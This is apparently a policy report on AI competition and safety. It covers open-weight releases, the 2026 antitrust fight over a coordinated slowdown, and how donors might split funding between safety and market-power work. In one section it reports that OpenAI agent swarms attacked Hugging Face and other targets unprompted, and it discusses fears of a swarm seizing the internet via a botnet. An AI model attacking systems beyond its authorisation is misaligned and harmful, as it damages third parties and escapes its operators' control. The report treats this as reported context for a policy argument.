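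The risk a new open model adds depends on what people can already download. If the model is slightly weaker at cyberattacks and biology than the best existing open model, its release gives criminals little new and gives businesses another supplier. If it is far more capable in these areas than existing open models, its developer has strong safety reasons to keep the weights private, because a release can't be undone. American developers could therefore compete with Chinese open models on price and reliability without being the first to publish a dangerous ability.

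### Which policies serve both aims

| Policy | Effect on safety | Effect on competition | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reports for the largest developers | Helps | Small | Legislators keep a revenue test and raise the compute threshold |
| Public computing capacity | Helps if safety researchers can use it | Helps startups | The state pays for enough capacity |
| Easier switching between model or cloud providers | Limits the damage from one failure | Helps | The new provider meets the same safety rules |
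| A licence for each advanced model | Helps if officials can judge the model | Hurts newcomers most | Public criteria and firm deadlines |
| Duties only for companies that adapt models | May hurt | Hurts small firms | Model developers share the duties |
| Publishing model weights | Hurts if the model adds a dangerous ability | Helps | Equally capable open models already exist |
| A ban on Chinese open models | Helps in sensitive systems, does little against criminals | Hurts | The ban is narrow and good alternatives exist |

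The first three policies serve both aims, though public computing is still mostly a plan. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, running CalCompute, the cluster planned under SB 53, would cost the University of California an "unknown but potentially significant amount", which private donations could partly cover. If the largest cloud firms made those donations as credits for their own services, CalCompute would do little to reduce dependence on those firms.

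Breaking up the largest providers is the hardest policy to assess. Vipra and Korinek treat it as a last resort. One of their options would stop investors in frontier developers from also investing in computing. A cloud firm that owned no models would have less reason to favour one developer, so more developers could get enough computing to reach the frontier. That would help competition but could also intensify the race to release models. Before separating cloud firms from model developers, a government should therefore require all frontier developers to test their models, so that the new rivals can't gain customers by skipping tests.

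## The dispute over an antitrust exemption for slowing AI development

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, which raised the question of whether competition law would let rivals slow down together. Within a week, consumers had sued four of the companies, and senators were arguing over an antitrust exemption, which would let competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. As of early December, there were no reports that Congress had passed an exemption or that the court had ruled.

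### From Amodei's essay to the lawsuit

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, started the dispute on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation letter. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He did not want to stop training, but thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

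The essay sets out three steps. In the first, each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Only the second step requires an agreement among competitors, and Amodei admitted that some useful forms of it were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei wanted the government to mediate and thought certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

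Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. OpenAI asked Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. But two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

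Some senators had taken up the idea of an exemption before Amodei's essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) revealed on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. A provision in that bill is far more likely to become law than a separate bill. The exemption was probably related to the July bill from Adam Schiff and Jim Banks about sharing information on the risks of frontier models.

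On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they accuse the four companies of agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products. The consumers want a jury trial, a court order against the agreement, and treble damages, meaning three times whatever the agreement cost them.

### The administration's two responses

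Leaders of all four companies went to the White House on 29 September, 11 days after the lawsuit, and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also signed. Trump published the two-page text with a page of signatures. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

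- systems that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks those systems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The controls cover the first step in Amodei's plan and part of the second, but do not limit the pace of development.

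The accord also gives the companies no legal protection when they meet. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum*, a 1940 case about oil companies, that informal approval by government officials does not make an illegal agreement legal. Only Congress can grant an exemption. Still, the Justice Department would find it awkward to prosecute companies for meetings the president had asked them to hold.

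The Trump administration was hostile to the exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's term, "moat-digging," is business slang for protecting a company from competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity because they were asking for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

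A draft AI bill that Anthropic had written leaked in October and put the company on the defensive, according to Gold (2026) in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined federal legislation. The outline's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier.

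The sequel gives the government a larger role in slowing AI development. If a law limits the pace of development, each company can comply without making an agreement with its rivals, so the antitrust problem mostly disappears.

### When an agreement among competitors is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court must therefore decide whether the companies made an agreement and, if so, whether it restrained trade unreasonably.

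A company can slow AI development by itself without making an agreement, and several can slow down at the same time if each decides alone. They risk breaking antitrust law when they commit to one another to slow down, even without a written contract, because a court can infer an agreement from what they said and did.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or *per se*. Fixing prices, rigging bids and dividing up customers are the standard examples. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that such an agreement harmed competition, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits.

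Judges assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can then show that it also helped competition, perhaps by letting them make a product that none could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

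Agreements to limit output are suspect because they usually work like a price rise. Suppose two developers each charge $20 a month and spend $1 billion on a new model every six months, because whichever skipped a release would lose customers to the other. If they agree to release only once a year, each saves $1 billion a year and keeps its customers, who still pay $20 a month but for an older product. Under a joint delay, neither developer loses customers by waiting, which is why the delay both helps safety and resembles a cartel. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase that a plaintiff could use as evidence in an antitrust case.

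Governments have challenged agreements to slow technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers would say that an agreement to slow development is different because it would make models safer, whereas the carmakers' agreements kept cars dirtier.

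That difference may not help them in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and design dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because judges may ask how an agreement affects competition, but not whether competition is a good thing. On that reasoning, a judge applying the rule of reason could refuse to count preventing a catastrophe as a benefit of slowing down.

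Lawyers for the companies could try to get around the case with two arguments. The first is that safety is a part of product quality that buyers can't see for themselves, so a shared standard helps them compare models and improves competition. The second is that a delay is only a minor part of a legitimate joint project. For example, if several companies run a two-month safety test together, a promise not to release a model halfway through is easier to defend. Neither argument works well for a general agreement to slow progress.

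### Sharing, testing and delaying

People who argue about "safety cooperation" often mean quite different activities, and the legal risk depends heavily on which one they have in mind.

| Cooperation | Example | Probable legal treatment | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | One company warns others about a trick that defeats safeguards | Rule of reason | Low, if the companies leave out prices, costs and launch plans |
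| Agreeing common tests | Companies choose one method for measuring help with biological weapons | Rule of reason | Low to moderate, depending on who writes the test and what happens to those who fail |
| Agreeing to delay models | Companies promise not to exceed a certain rate of progress | Possibly illegal in itself, and hard to defend under the rule of reason | High |

AI developers can warn each other about a security flaw while revealing little that would help them compete less. Leading developers already exchange such information through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. Problems arise when a safety finding contains commercial information. If Anthropic told Google that an unreleased model had failed a cyberattack test and would need three more months of work, Google would learn when Anthropic planned to launch and could relax its own schedule. The companies can reduce this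 risk by passing findings through an independent group that removes dates and product names.

Common tests are legal in many industries, and they can help smaller companies, which would otherwise have to invent their own. But competitors who write a test can also use it against a rival. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court let such a claim go ahead. A gas burner maker alleged that a trade association, partly influenced by the maker's competitors, had refused to approve its burner after unfair tests, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it.

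Cloud firms would be the AI equivalent of the gas companies. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft helped write a safety test and then refused to host any model that failed it, a small developer could lose access to computing because of a test its competitors helped design. The companies would face less antitrust risk if outside experts wrote the test, published the criteria and let any developer take it, and if each cloud firm decided for itself what to do with the results.

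Judges usually reserve the *per se* rule for practices they know well, and courts have little experience with agreements to slow AI development, so a judge might apply the rule of reason instead. The companies would still have to show some benefit to competition, and the *Professional Engineers* case would make that difficult.

The details of a delay also matter. A promise to wait for the result of a specific test has a clear purpose and a natural end, unlike a promise to improve models at half the usual rate, which the companies could enforce only by monitoring one another's research.

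### What the plaintiffs have to prove

The plaintiffs in *Buist* have no internal documents or confidential witnesses and base their complaint on executives' public statements and press reports. They write that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, the other leaders' responses as the acceptance and Lehane's remark as the confirmation.

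Nobody can dispute that the executives made the public statements the plaintiffs rely on, but the companies can still deny that they made an agreement. An executive can praise a rival's proposal without promising to carry it out. Lehane said that the companies had been working together, which could mean sharing safety findings, designing tests or limiting the pace of development. Only the last would clearly support the plaintiffs' claim. The Supreme Court requires plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible before a case can go ahead, so the lawsuit may depend on how the judge interprets a few sentences. If it goes ahead, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' emails and meeting notes, which would show what the cooperation involved.

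The plaintiffs also use the discussion of a waiver against the companies. They argue that asking whether the conduct was lawful shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without an answer shows intent. They point out that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to slow down.

The first half of this argument is weak. A careful company should ask Congress about the law. The Constitution protects companies that petition the government, even jointly, although a judge may still admit their petitions as evidence of their purpose. The second half is stronger because Altman said publicly that OpenAI would not wait.

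Stan notes that the plaintiffs don't accuse the companies of faking their concern about safety. They don't need to, since good motives are no defence to an illegal agreement.

Harm to customers may be the hardest thing to prove. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the potential victims as paid subscribers. If slower progress made a subscription worth $1 a month less to 10 million people for six months, they would lose $60 million, and treble damages would be $180 million. To justify any such figure, the plaintiffs would have to show which improvements the companies would have released sooner, and Amodei predicted that progress would "still seem fast".

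### What guidance, a letter or an exemption would provide

Washington could reassure the companies in three main ways:

| Instrument | What it gives the companies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | A general account of which cooperation the Justice Department and FTC would leave alone | The agencies can withdraw it, and it binds no court |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current view of one specific plan | Consumers and states can still sue |
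| Statutory exemption | Immunity for the conduct that Congress lists | Foreign law, and state law unless Congress overrides it |

Guidance has helped with a similar problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC declared that companies could usually share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. But agencies can easily withdraw guidance, as these two did in December 2024 with their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors. Ferguson and the other Republican commissioner voted against the withdrawal.

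Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which tells them whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Reviews can take months, although in 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The procedure covers only proposed conduct, so the companies can't use it to approve work they have already done. A letter would not have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing, because it only describes what the department itself plans to do.

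The companies might prefer an exemption because it would protect them from private lawsuits. Its value would depend on the wording. In 2015 Congress passed an exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, but excluded price-fixing, the division of markets and the exchange of information about "future competitive planning". An AI exemption with the same exclusions would cover warnings about dangerous behaviour in models but not an agreement to delay releasing them, because release dates are part of future competitive planning.

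The public debate has mixed up several proposals that differ in scope. According to Gold, the senators' provision in the defence bill was narrow, and Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain conversations. Law360 describes the companies' request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A senator could reasonably support the defence bill provision but oppose the broad exemption.

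Even a broad American exemption would leave the companies exposed to competition law abroad. European and British law can apply to agreements that affect customers in those markets, wherever the companies made them. The European Commission brought the diesel case against carmakers even though they had not fixed prices.

### Who should set the pace

The companies have a serious argument for an exemption. A developer that slows down alone loses customers, and its rivals still advance AI almost as quickly. Uncertainty about the law can also discourage cooperation that is probably legal, because a company lawyer who sees a risk of treble damages will tell engineers not to take part. A public agreement checked by independent evaluators would be easier to supervise than most agreements among competitors.

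Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not trust Amodei to decide the pace. Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. It has had two profitable quarters in a row, is preparing to go public and talks of a $30 trillion potential market. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though outsiders can't easily check how much.

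The leading AI company might gain if every company slowed down equally. If a rival needs four months to reach the leader's present position, it would need eight at half speed, so the leader would keep its advantage for twice as long. But if the limit applied only to models above a certain level of ability, the leader would have to wait while the others caught up. Anthropic's critics would have a much weaker case against that kind of limit.

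The charge that the companies want to shield themselves from competition also depends on what comes with the exemption. If four companies slowed down and nobody else had to, Meta, a startup or a Chinese laboratory could overtake them. The exemption would therefore shield them well only if it came with rules that hold back everyone else, because the leaders could then negotiate the pace among themselves and no outsider could exceed it. This is why Ferguson's objection to the companies' request for both makes sense. The companies can answer that they need both because a slowdown that outsiders are free to ignore would not make anyone safer. If they are right, it is even more important that someone other than the leading companies sets the limit.

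Two Republican senators criticised the exemption on 15 September, and Mark (2026) reposted their comments in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. The best argument for their position is that if AI is dangerous enough to justify suspending competition, voters can expect elected officials to write the limits and answer for them. An exemption would leave the most important decisions to executives whose first duty is to shareholders. But if Congress passes neither an exemption nor a safety law, the companies will go on racing.

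Hanley and Rao (2026) of the Open Markets Institute call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and would have the government run the talks. Officials could then choose the subjects, keep a record and make the decisions. Companies would supply facts and argue for what they want, which antitrust law already allows.

Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act offers a model for such talks. It lets officials bring competitors together to make voluntary agreements when the country faces a direct threat to its defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement get a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no plan less harmful to competition would work, and the antitrust agencies then monitor the agreement. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Officials normally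 use the law to increase production, so an agreement to slow it would be unusual, and courts might not accept it.

Government-run talks also depend on the government wanting to hold them. Trump has told the companies to police themselves, and Hanley and Rao offer their plan as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Officials would need enough technical knowledge to notice when a company's safety argument was really a commercial one.

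For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists whether companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that agency guidance would be enough. One contributor thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within existing law. Another wanted regulation in advance, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public.

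One contributor warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". An example is *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipe, which they called a fire hazard. They won by four votes, and the Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity.

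One contributor preferred agency guidance to a statute because agencies can change it as technology develops, while another doubted that today's agencies would do much better than Congress. At least one would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination. The Chamber quotes only seven answers, without names, so the forum is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how many experts hold each view.

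### Competition law reaches Congress through safety

Within days, Amodei's proposal made competition law central to the AI debate in Congress, something years of complaints about cloud contracts and chip supply had not done. Gold wrote that the earlier attempt to amend the defence bill had "taken on new significance" because of the fight over safety. This is evidence against the simple claim that attention to safety crowds out attention to market power.

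The debate was about whether to relax competition law for the leading developers, and it did not require Congress to examine Nvidia's sales methods, the cost of leaving a cloud provider or the terms of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. Judged by its stated purpose, most of the debate counts as attention to safety rather than market power.

State officials may have connected safety and competition more clearly. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to pass AI safety and transparency laws without shielding the leading companies from competition. Their view would matter because states can bring their own antitrust cases. But Chen doesn't name any of the 26 or quote their appeal. The article also puts 2026 spending on AI lobbying at $1.2 billion, about nine times Bloomberg Government's figure for 2025,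 so its account of the appeal needs confirmation.

The dispute could still lead to closer scrutiny of the providers. If the *Buist* case goes ahead, the plaintiffs may obtain the kind of documents the public has rarely seen about how four of the largest developers compete with one another. Senators who object to a few executives deciding how fast AI improves may also start to ask why so few companies have that power.

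## Arguments over where the next dollar should go

A donor who thinks safety matters more than market power may still do more good by giving the next dollar to work on market power. Early donors to a cause can fund its best projects, leaving later donors to choose among the rest. The next dollar can therefore achieve more in a small field than in a large one, even if the large field deserves most of the money.

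Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Neglectedness is how little other people already spend on it, and tractability is how much of the problem extra resources would solve. The charity 80,000 Hours multiplies three fractions:

good per extra dollar = (good ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

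Safety is the larger problem on most accounts, because the worst outcome is that everyone dies. Market power is more neglected, since foundations spend far less on it. It is unclear how tractable either problem is. Testers can find a flaw in a model within days, but nobody knows how to guarantee control of systems much smarter than people. Competition lawyers know how to stop a merger, but only an agency or a court has the power to do so.

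### A simple allocation model

Suppose the value of all spending is

V = w_s ln S + w_m ln M

where S is yearly spending on safety and M is yearly spending on market power. The weights w_s and w_m combine scale and tractability. The logarithm means that each doubling of spending adds the same value, so each dollar achieves less than the one before. The next dollar is worth w_s/S in safety and w_m/M in market power. Moving money from one field to the other raises the total until these two values are equal, so the best split is S/M = w_s/w_m.

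If safety research receives about $600 million and work on market power about $30 million, the next dollar does more for market power unless safety matters more than 20 times as much. A donor who thinks safety matters ten times as much should give the next $30 million to market power, raising its total to $60 million. After that, $10 of every $11 should go to safety.

The threshold of 20 depends heavily on whose money counts:

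| What counts | Safety | Market power | Safety must matter more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The round numbers above | $600 million | $30 million | 20 times as much |
| Plus British and American safety institutes, and the estimated AI share of competition budgets | $690 million | $42–91 million | 8–16 times |
| Plus the low estimate of Anthropic's safety computing | $1,290 million | $42–91 million | 14–31 times |
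| Safety institutes, and all British and American competition work | $690 million | $637 million | 1.1 times |

The last row overstates what governments spend on AI providers, since most competition lawyers work on other industries. But an agency can move those lawyers to a large AI case, while a foundation can only redirect money it already has. The second row better reflects current work, and the last shows how much the answer could change if agencies made AI their priority.

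Returns may also fall faster or more slowly than the logarithm implies. If the next dollar is worth w/S^η in safety and w/M^η in market power, where w is each field's own weight, the threshold becomes 20^η, which is about 4.5 when η is 0.5 and 400 when η is 2. The logarithmic model can also fail for very small fields. With M at $0.5 million, it would favour market power unless safety mattered 1,200 times as much, which greatly overstates the value of the first few grants. A $50,000 study of cloud contracts may achieve little if nobody can afford the lawyers to use it.

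If half of every market-power dollar is wasted, the formula contains ln(M/2), which equals ln M − ln 2. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the value of the next dollar. Each new dollar accomplishes less, but earlier dollars also left more good projects undone, and the two effects cancel.

A more serious problem is that donors can't buy enforcement. They can pay economists, support private lawsuits and help groups file complaints, but can't pay the Justice Department to sue Nvidia. Suppose outside work accounts for a tenth of what can be achieved against market power, and officials' decisions account for the rest. The weight w_m for a donor is then a tenth as large, and safety has to matter only twice as much as market power to deserve the next dollar.

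Larger public budgets can't always solve this either. Under the EU's usual turnover rules, the European Commission could not review Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, no matter how many officials it had.

Safety donors are also limited by how fast organisations can grow. In PierreChuzeville's funding model, this limit leaves billions of dollars unspent. If the next safety dollar would go unspent for three years, a donor should compare market-power work today with safety work three years from now.

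### The case for safety first

Courts and governments have undone monopolies, but nobody can reverse an extinction or recall a pathogen once it has spread. The Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. Customers had overpaid for years, but they could still benefit from the change.

Supporters of safety work add that competition is worth nothing if everyone is dead. That is true, but it changes the comparison only slightly. A 10% chance of everyone dying lowers the expected value of future competition by 10%, which is small compared with a threshold of 20. The size of the loss is a much better argument for giving safety a large weight.

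A second argument for giving the next dollar to safety research is that other people are willing to pay to fight market power. Rivals and customers lose money to a monopolist and can sue for treble damages. No one could collect damages after a global catastrophe, and many of the people harmed would never have bought the product, so safety research depends more on donors, governments and the developers themselves. The argument is weaker for AI than for most industries, because a startup that rents its computing from Amazon or Google may be afraid to sue its supplier. Safety research also has many more funders than it had a few years ago.

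The third argument concerns short timelines, which favour quick projects over slow ones in both fields. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect ten years later. If AI could cause a catastrophe within two years, a lawsuit that long would come too late, as would a doctoral programme in alignment. A new safeguard might be ready in time, and some competition decisions, such as the one on Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, are only months away.

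### The case for market power first

Market power could decide whether ordinary workers gain from AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from one foreign supplier. Firms in one sector use AI to replace unskilled workers, who crowd into the other sector and push down wages there. The supplier charges each firm an access fee plus a usage fee for each unit of output.

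In standard models, a higher price for a machine helps the workers it replaces, because firms start hiring people again. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, firms either adopt AI or don't. If a worker costs a firm $20 an hour and AI does the same work for $5, the firm will keep using AI even if the price rises to $15. The dismissed worker doesn't get the job back and has to pay more for what the firm sells. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm" because AI lowers displaced workers' real wages when it arrives, and its supplier can lower them again by raising prices.

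They split the effect on a country's welfare into three parts:

welfare with AI ÷ welfare without AI = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (new income ÷ old income)

Here α is the share of spending that goes to the sector using AI, F is a firm's existing fixed cost, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. The middle term represents the loss of product variety, since a higher access fee means the market can support fewer firms.

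Suppose α is one half and σ is 3. AI cuts unit costs by 30%, which multiplies welfare by 1.20. An access fee worth two thirds of existing fixed costs multiplies welfare by 0.88. If national income also falls by 10%, because wages drop and the fees go abroad, the country is about 5% worse off than without AI. Capping only one fee may not help, because the supplier can raise the other.

The model doesn't estimate how large these losses would be in practice. It fits a country that buys all its AI from abroad much better than the United States, where most of the leading providers are based. Athey and Scott Morton think it may also be a useful approximation where domestic profits aren't widely shared. They warn that limiting providers' profits too aggressively could weaken the incentive to develop better AI. They also find that broad gains require both low AI prices and productive jobs for displaced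 workers. Some of the best spending to help those workers might therefore go to training or care services, rather than to safety research or work on market power.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025) reach a different conclusion about prices during the transition. In their model, an AI firm that values both profit and welfare should price closer to cost, but one that mainly values stable employment should charge even more than a profit-maximising firm in the short run. High prices can slow job losses if they delay adoption, but they help much less once firms have adopted AI, which is the situation Athey and Scott Morton describe. Restrepo is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

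Wheeler's warning about takeovers after an AI crash is a reason to act early. Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, compares the danger to what happened to railways after the financial panic of 1893. Companies with about a quarter of America's track went bankrupt, and bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined many of them into a few large systems. A similar AI crash would leave developers unable to pay for the computing they had promised to buy, while the largest cloud firms would still have income from their other businesses. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025), Wheeler said three companies already control two thirds of AI computing.

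American merger law could make such takeovers harder to stop. A buyer can defend a merger by showing that its target is about to fail and that no buyer that would harm competition less has made a reasonable offer. Work on competition before a crash could identify smaller buyers and keep cloud contracts from tying a failing developer to one rescuer. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare now to deny bailouts to the largest technology companies. This would avoid rewarding those companies for reckless spending, but denying help to weaker companies too could speed up the takeovers Wheeler fears.

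The history of the internet is another argument for acting early. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) says that the large technology companies benefited from open standards, built closed services on top of them, and now want to do the same in AI. Bologa finds growing support for intervention among people who draw this lesson, while opponents fear that antitrust scrutiny would slow innovation and adoption.

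### Is concentration a bigger danger than misalignment?

Some people who worry about AI risk think concentrated power is more likely than AI escaping human control, because an escape requires something to go wrong with the AI, while power can concentrate when AI works as intended and its owners keep the profits. A system that obeys its owner perfectly is also a better tool for gaining power, so progress on alignment could make concentration worse. Korinek and Vipra warn in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that a concentrated market could lead to an "unprecedented accumulation of power" as AI becomes more powerful.

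Saying that the chance to prevent this will disappear within a few years is a much stronger claim. It usually depends on a model in which a small technical lead compounds, lobbying weakens the law, legislators react late and workers lose their leverage.

If two AI laboratories improve at the same exponential rate, the leader's relative advantage stays constant. Suppose both laboratories' systems double in ability every seven months and one laboratory is four months behind. The leader's system will always be 2^(4/7), or about 1.5, times as capable as its rival's. The ratio grows only if the leader improves faster, perhaps because its AI does more of its research. That could happen, but rivals can also catch up by training on the leader's outputs or adapting models with published weights.

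The restraint a law places on companies after lobbying can be written as P × (1 − C), where P is the strength of the law and C is the fraction of it that companies neutralise. If P doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 while C rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the restraint falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The formula is reasonable, but forecasts of a rapid rise in C rely on lobbying growth that hasn't lasted. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending grew almost sevenfold between 2023 and 2024, to about $1.8 million. At that rate it would have passed $80 million in 2026, but spending in the first half of the year puts it on pace for about $4.4 million. Money is also a poor measure of influence, as AI companies' losses in the midterms suggest.

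The assumption that laws come slowly fits market power better than safety. If the public takes 18 months to recognise a problem and legislators take another 30 to act, the law comes four years after the problem starts. California moved faster on safety, where its governor signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. Congress has spent much longer on competition bills for digital platforms without passing the main one.

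The argument about workers is the hardest to test. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites a version of it in which strikes, consumer choice and votes restrain the powerful because economies and states need people's work and consent. If AI replaces that work, these restraints may weaken. But people who lose their jobs can still vote, and in November 2026 voters restricted data centres in nearly every local measure. The long-term danger is plausible, but the argument doesn't establish when it would become irreversible.

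The argument that concentration is the greater danger is much less certain without the forecast dates. It is still a good reason not to spend everything on alignment, since a monopolist can own an aligned model. But companies' market power is only one route to concentrated power. A government that took control of the leading laboratories could be just as dangerous, and antitrust law would do little to stop it.

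### What 272 experts expected

The best survey evidence on scale comes from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, who questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Each had worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial contributions to research on it. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies.

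The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. 214 people completed all three rounds. For each risk they said they knew well, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. A "catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy, within five years.

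| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| An unsafe race between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralisation came close to the main safety risks, and the differences between them were smaller than the uncertainty. The 95% interval was 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation and 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks got more votes, at 26.8%.

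The survey and the counts of federal documents use the same broad category of power centralisation, which covers much more than provider market power. The survey also had no questions about which measures would work or what they would cost, so the study doesn't assess tractability. It does describe competition policy, labour protections and governance as better suited to such structural problems than developers' safety teams are.

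The percentages can still serve as rough weights in the allocation model. Adding the chances for dangerous capabilities, weapons and AI pursuing its own goals gives 59.5%, which overstates safety's weight because these risks overlap. The total is 3.3 times the figure for power centralisation, far below the threshold of 20. If both problems were equally tractable, the next dollar would go to market power if providers' market power accounted for more than about a sixth of the risk from power centralisation.

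That result depends on treating every catastrophe as equally bad. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so preventing a million deaths would be worth about $13 trillion, or 130 times the survey's financial threshold. If the average safety catastrophe were ten times as bad as the average catastrophe from concentrated power, the ratio would rise from 3.3 to 33, and the next dollar would go to safety. The paper acknowledges that its types of harm may not be equivalent, and suggests that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

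The absolute percentages are probably too high. Specialists tend to rate extreme events as more likely than skilled forecasters do, and people who are worried about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. This bias matters less when comparing risks if it affects them all equally. But only 80 of the experts said they knew about power centralisation, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities, and each group may exaggerate the risk it studies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis.

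### An unsettled market

Nobody knows which AI companies will have market power in five years, so a donor could easily pay to solve the wrong problem. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Where value and power go |
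|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Applications and distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only general-purpose ones | Low | Firms with special data and industry knowledge |
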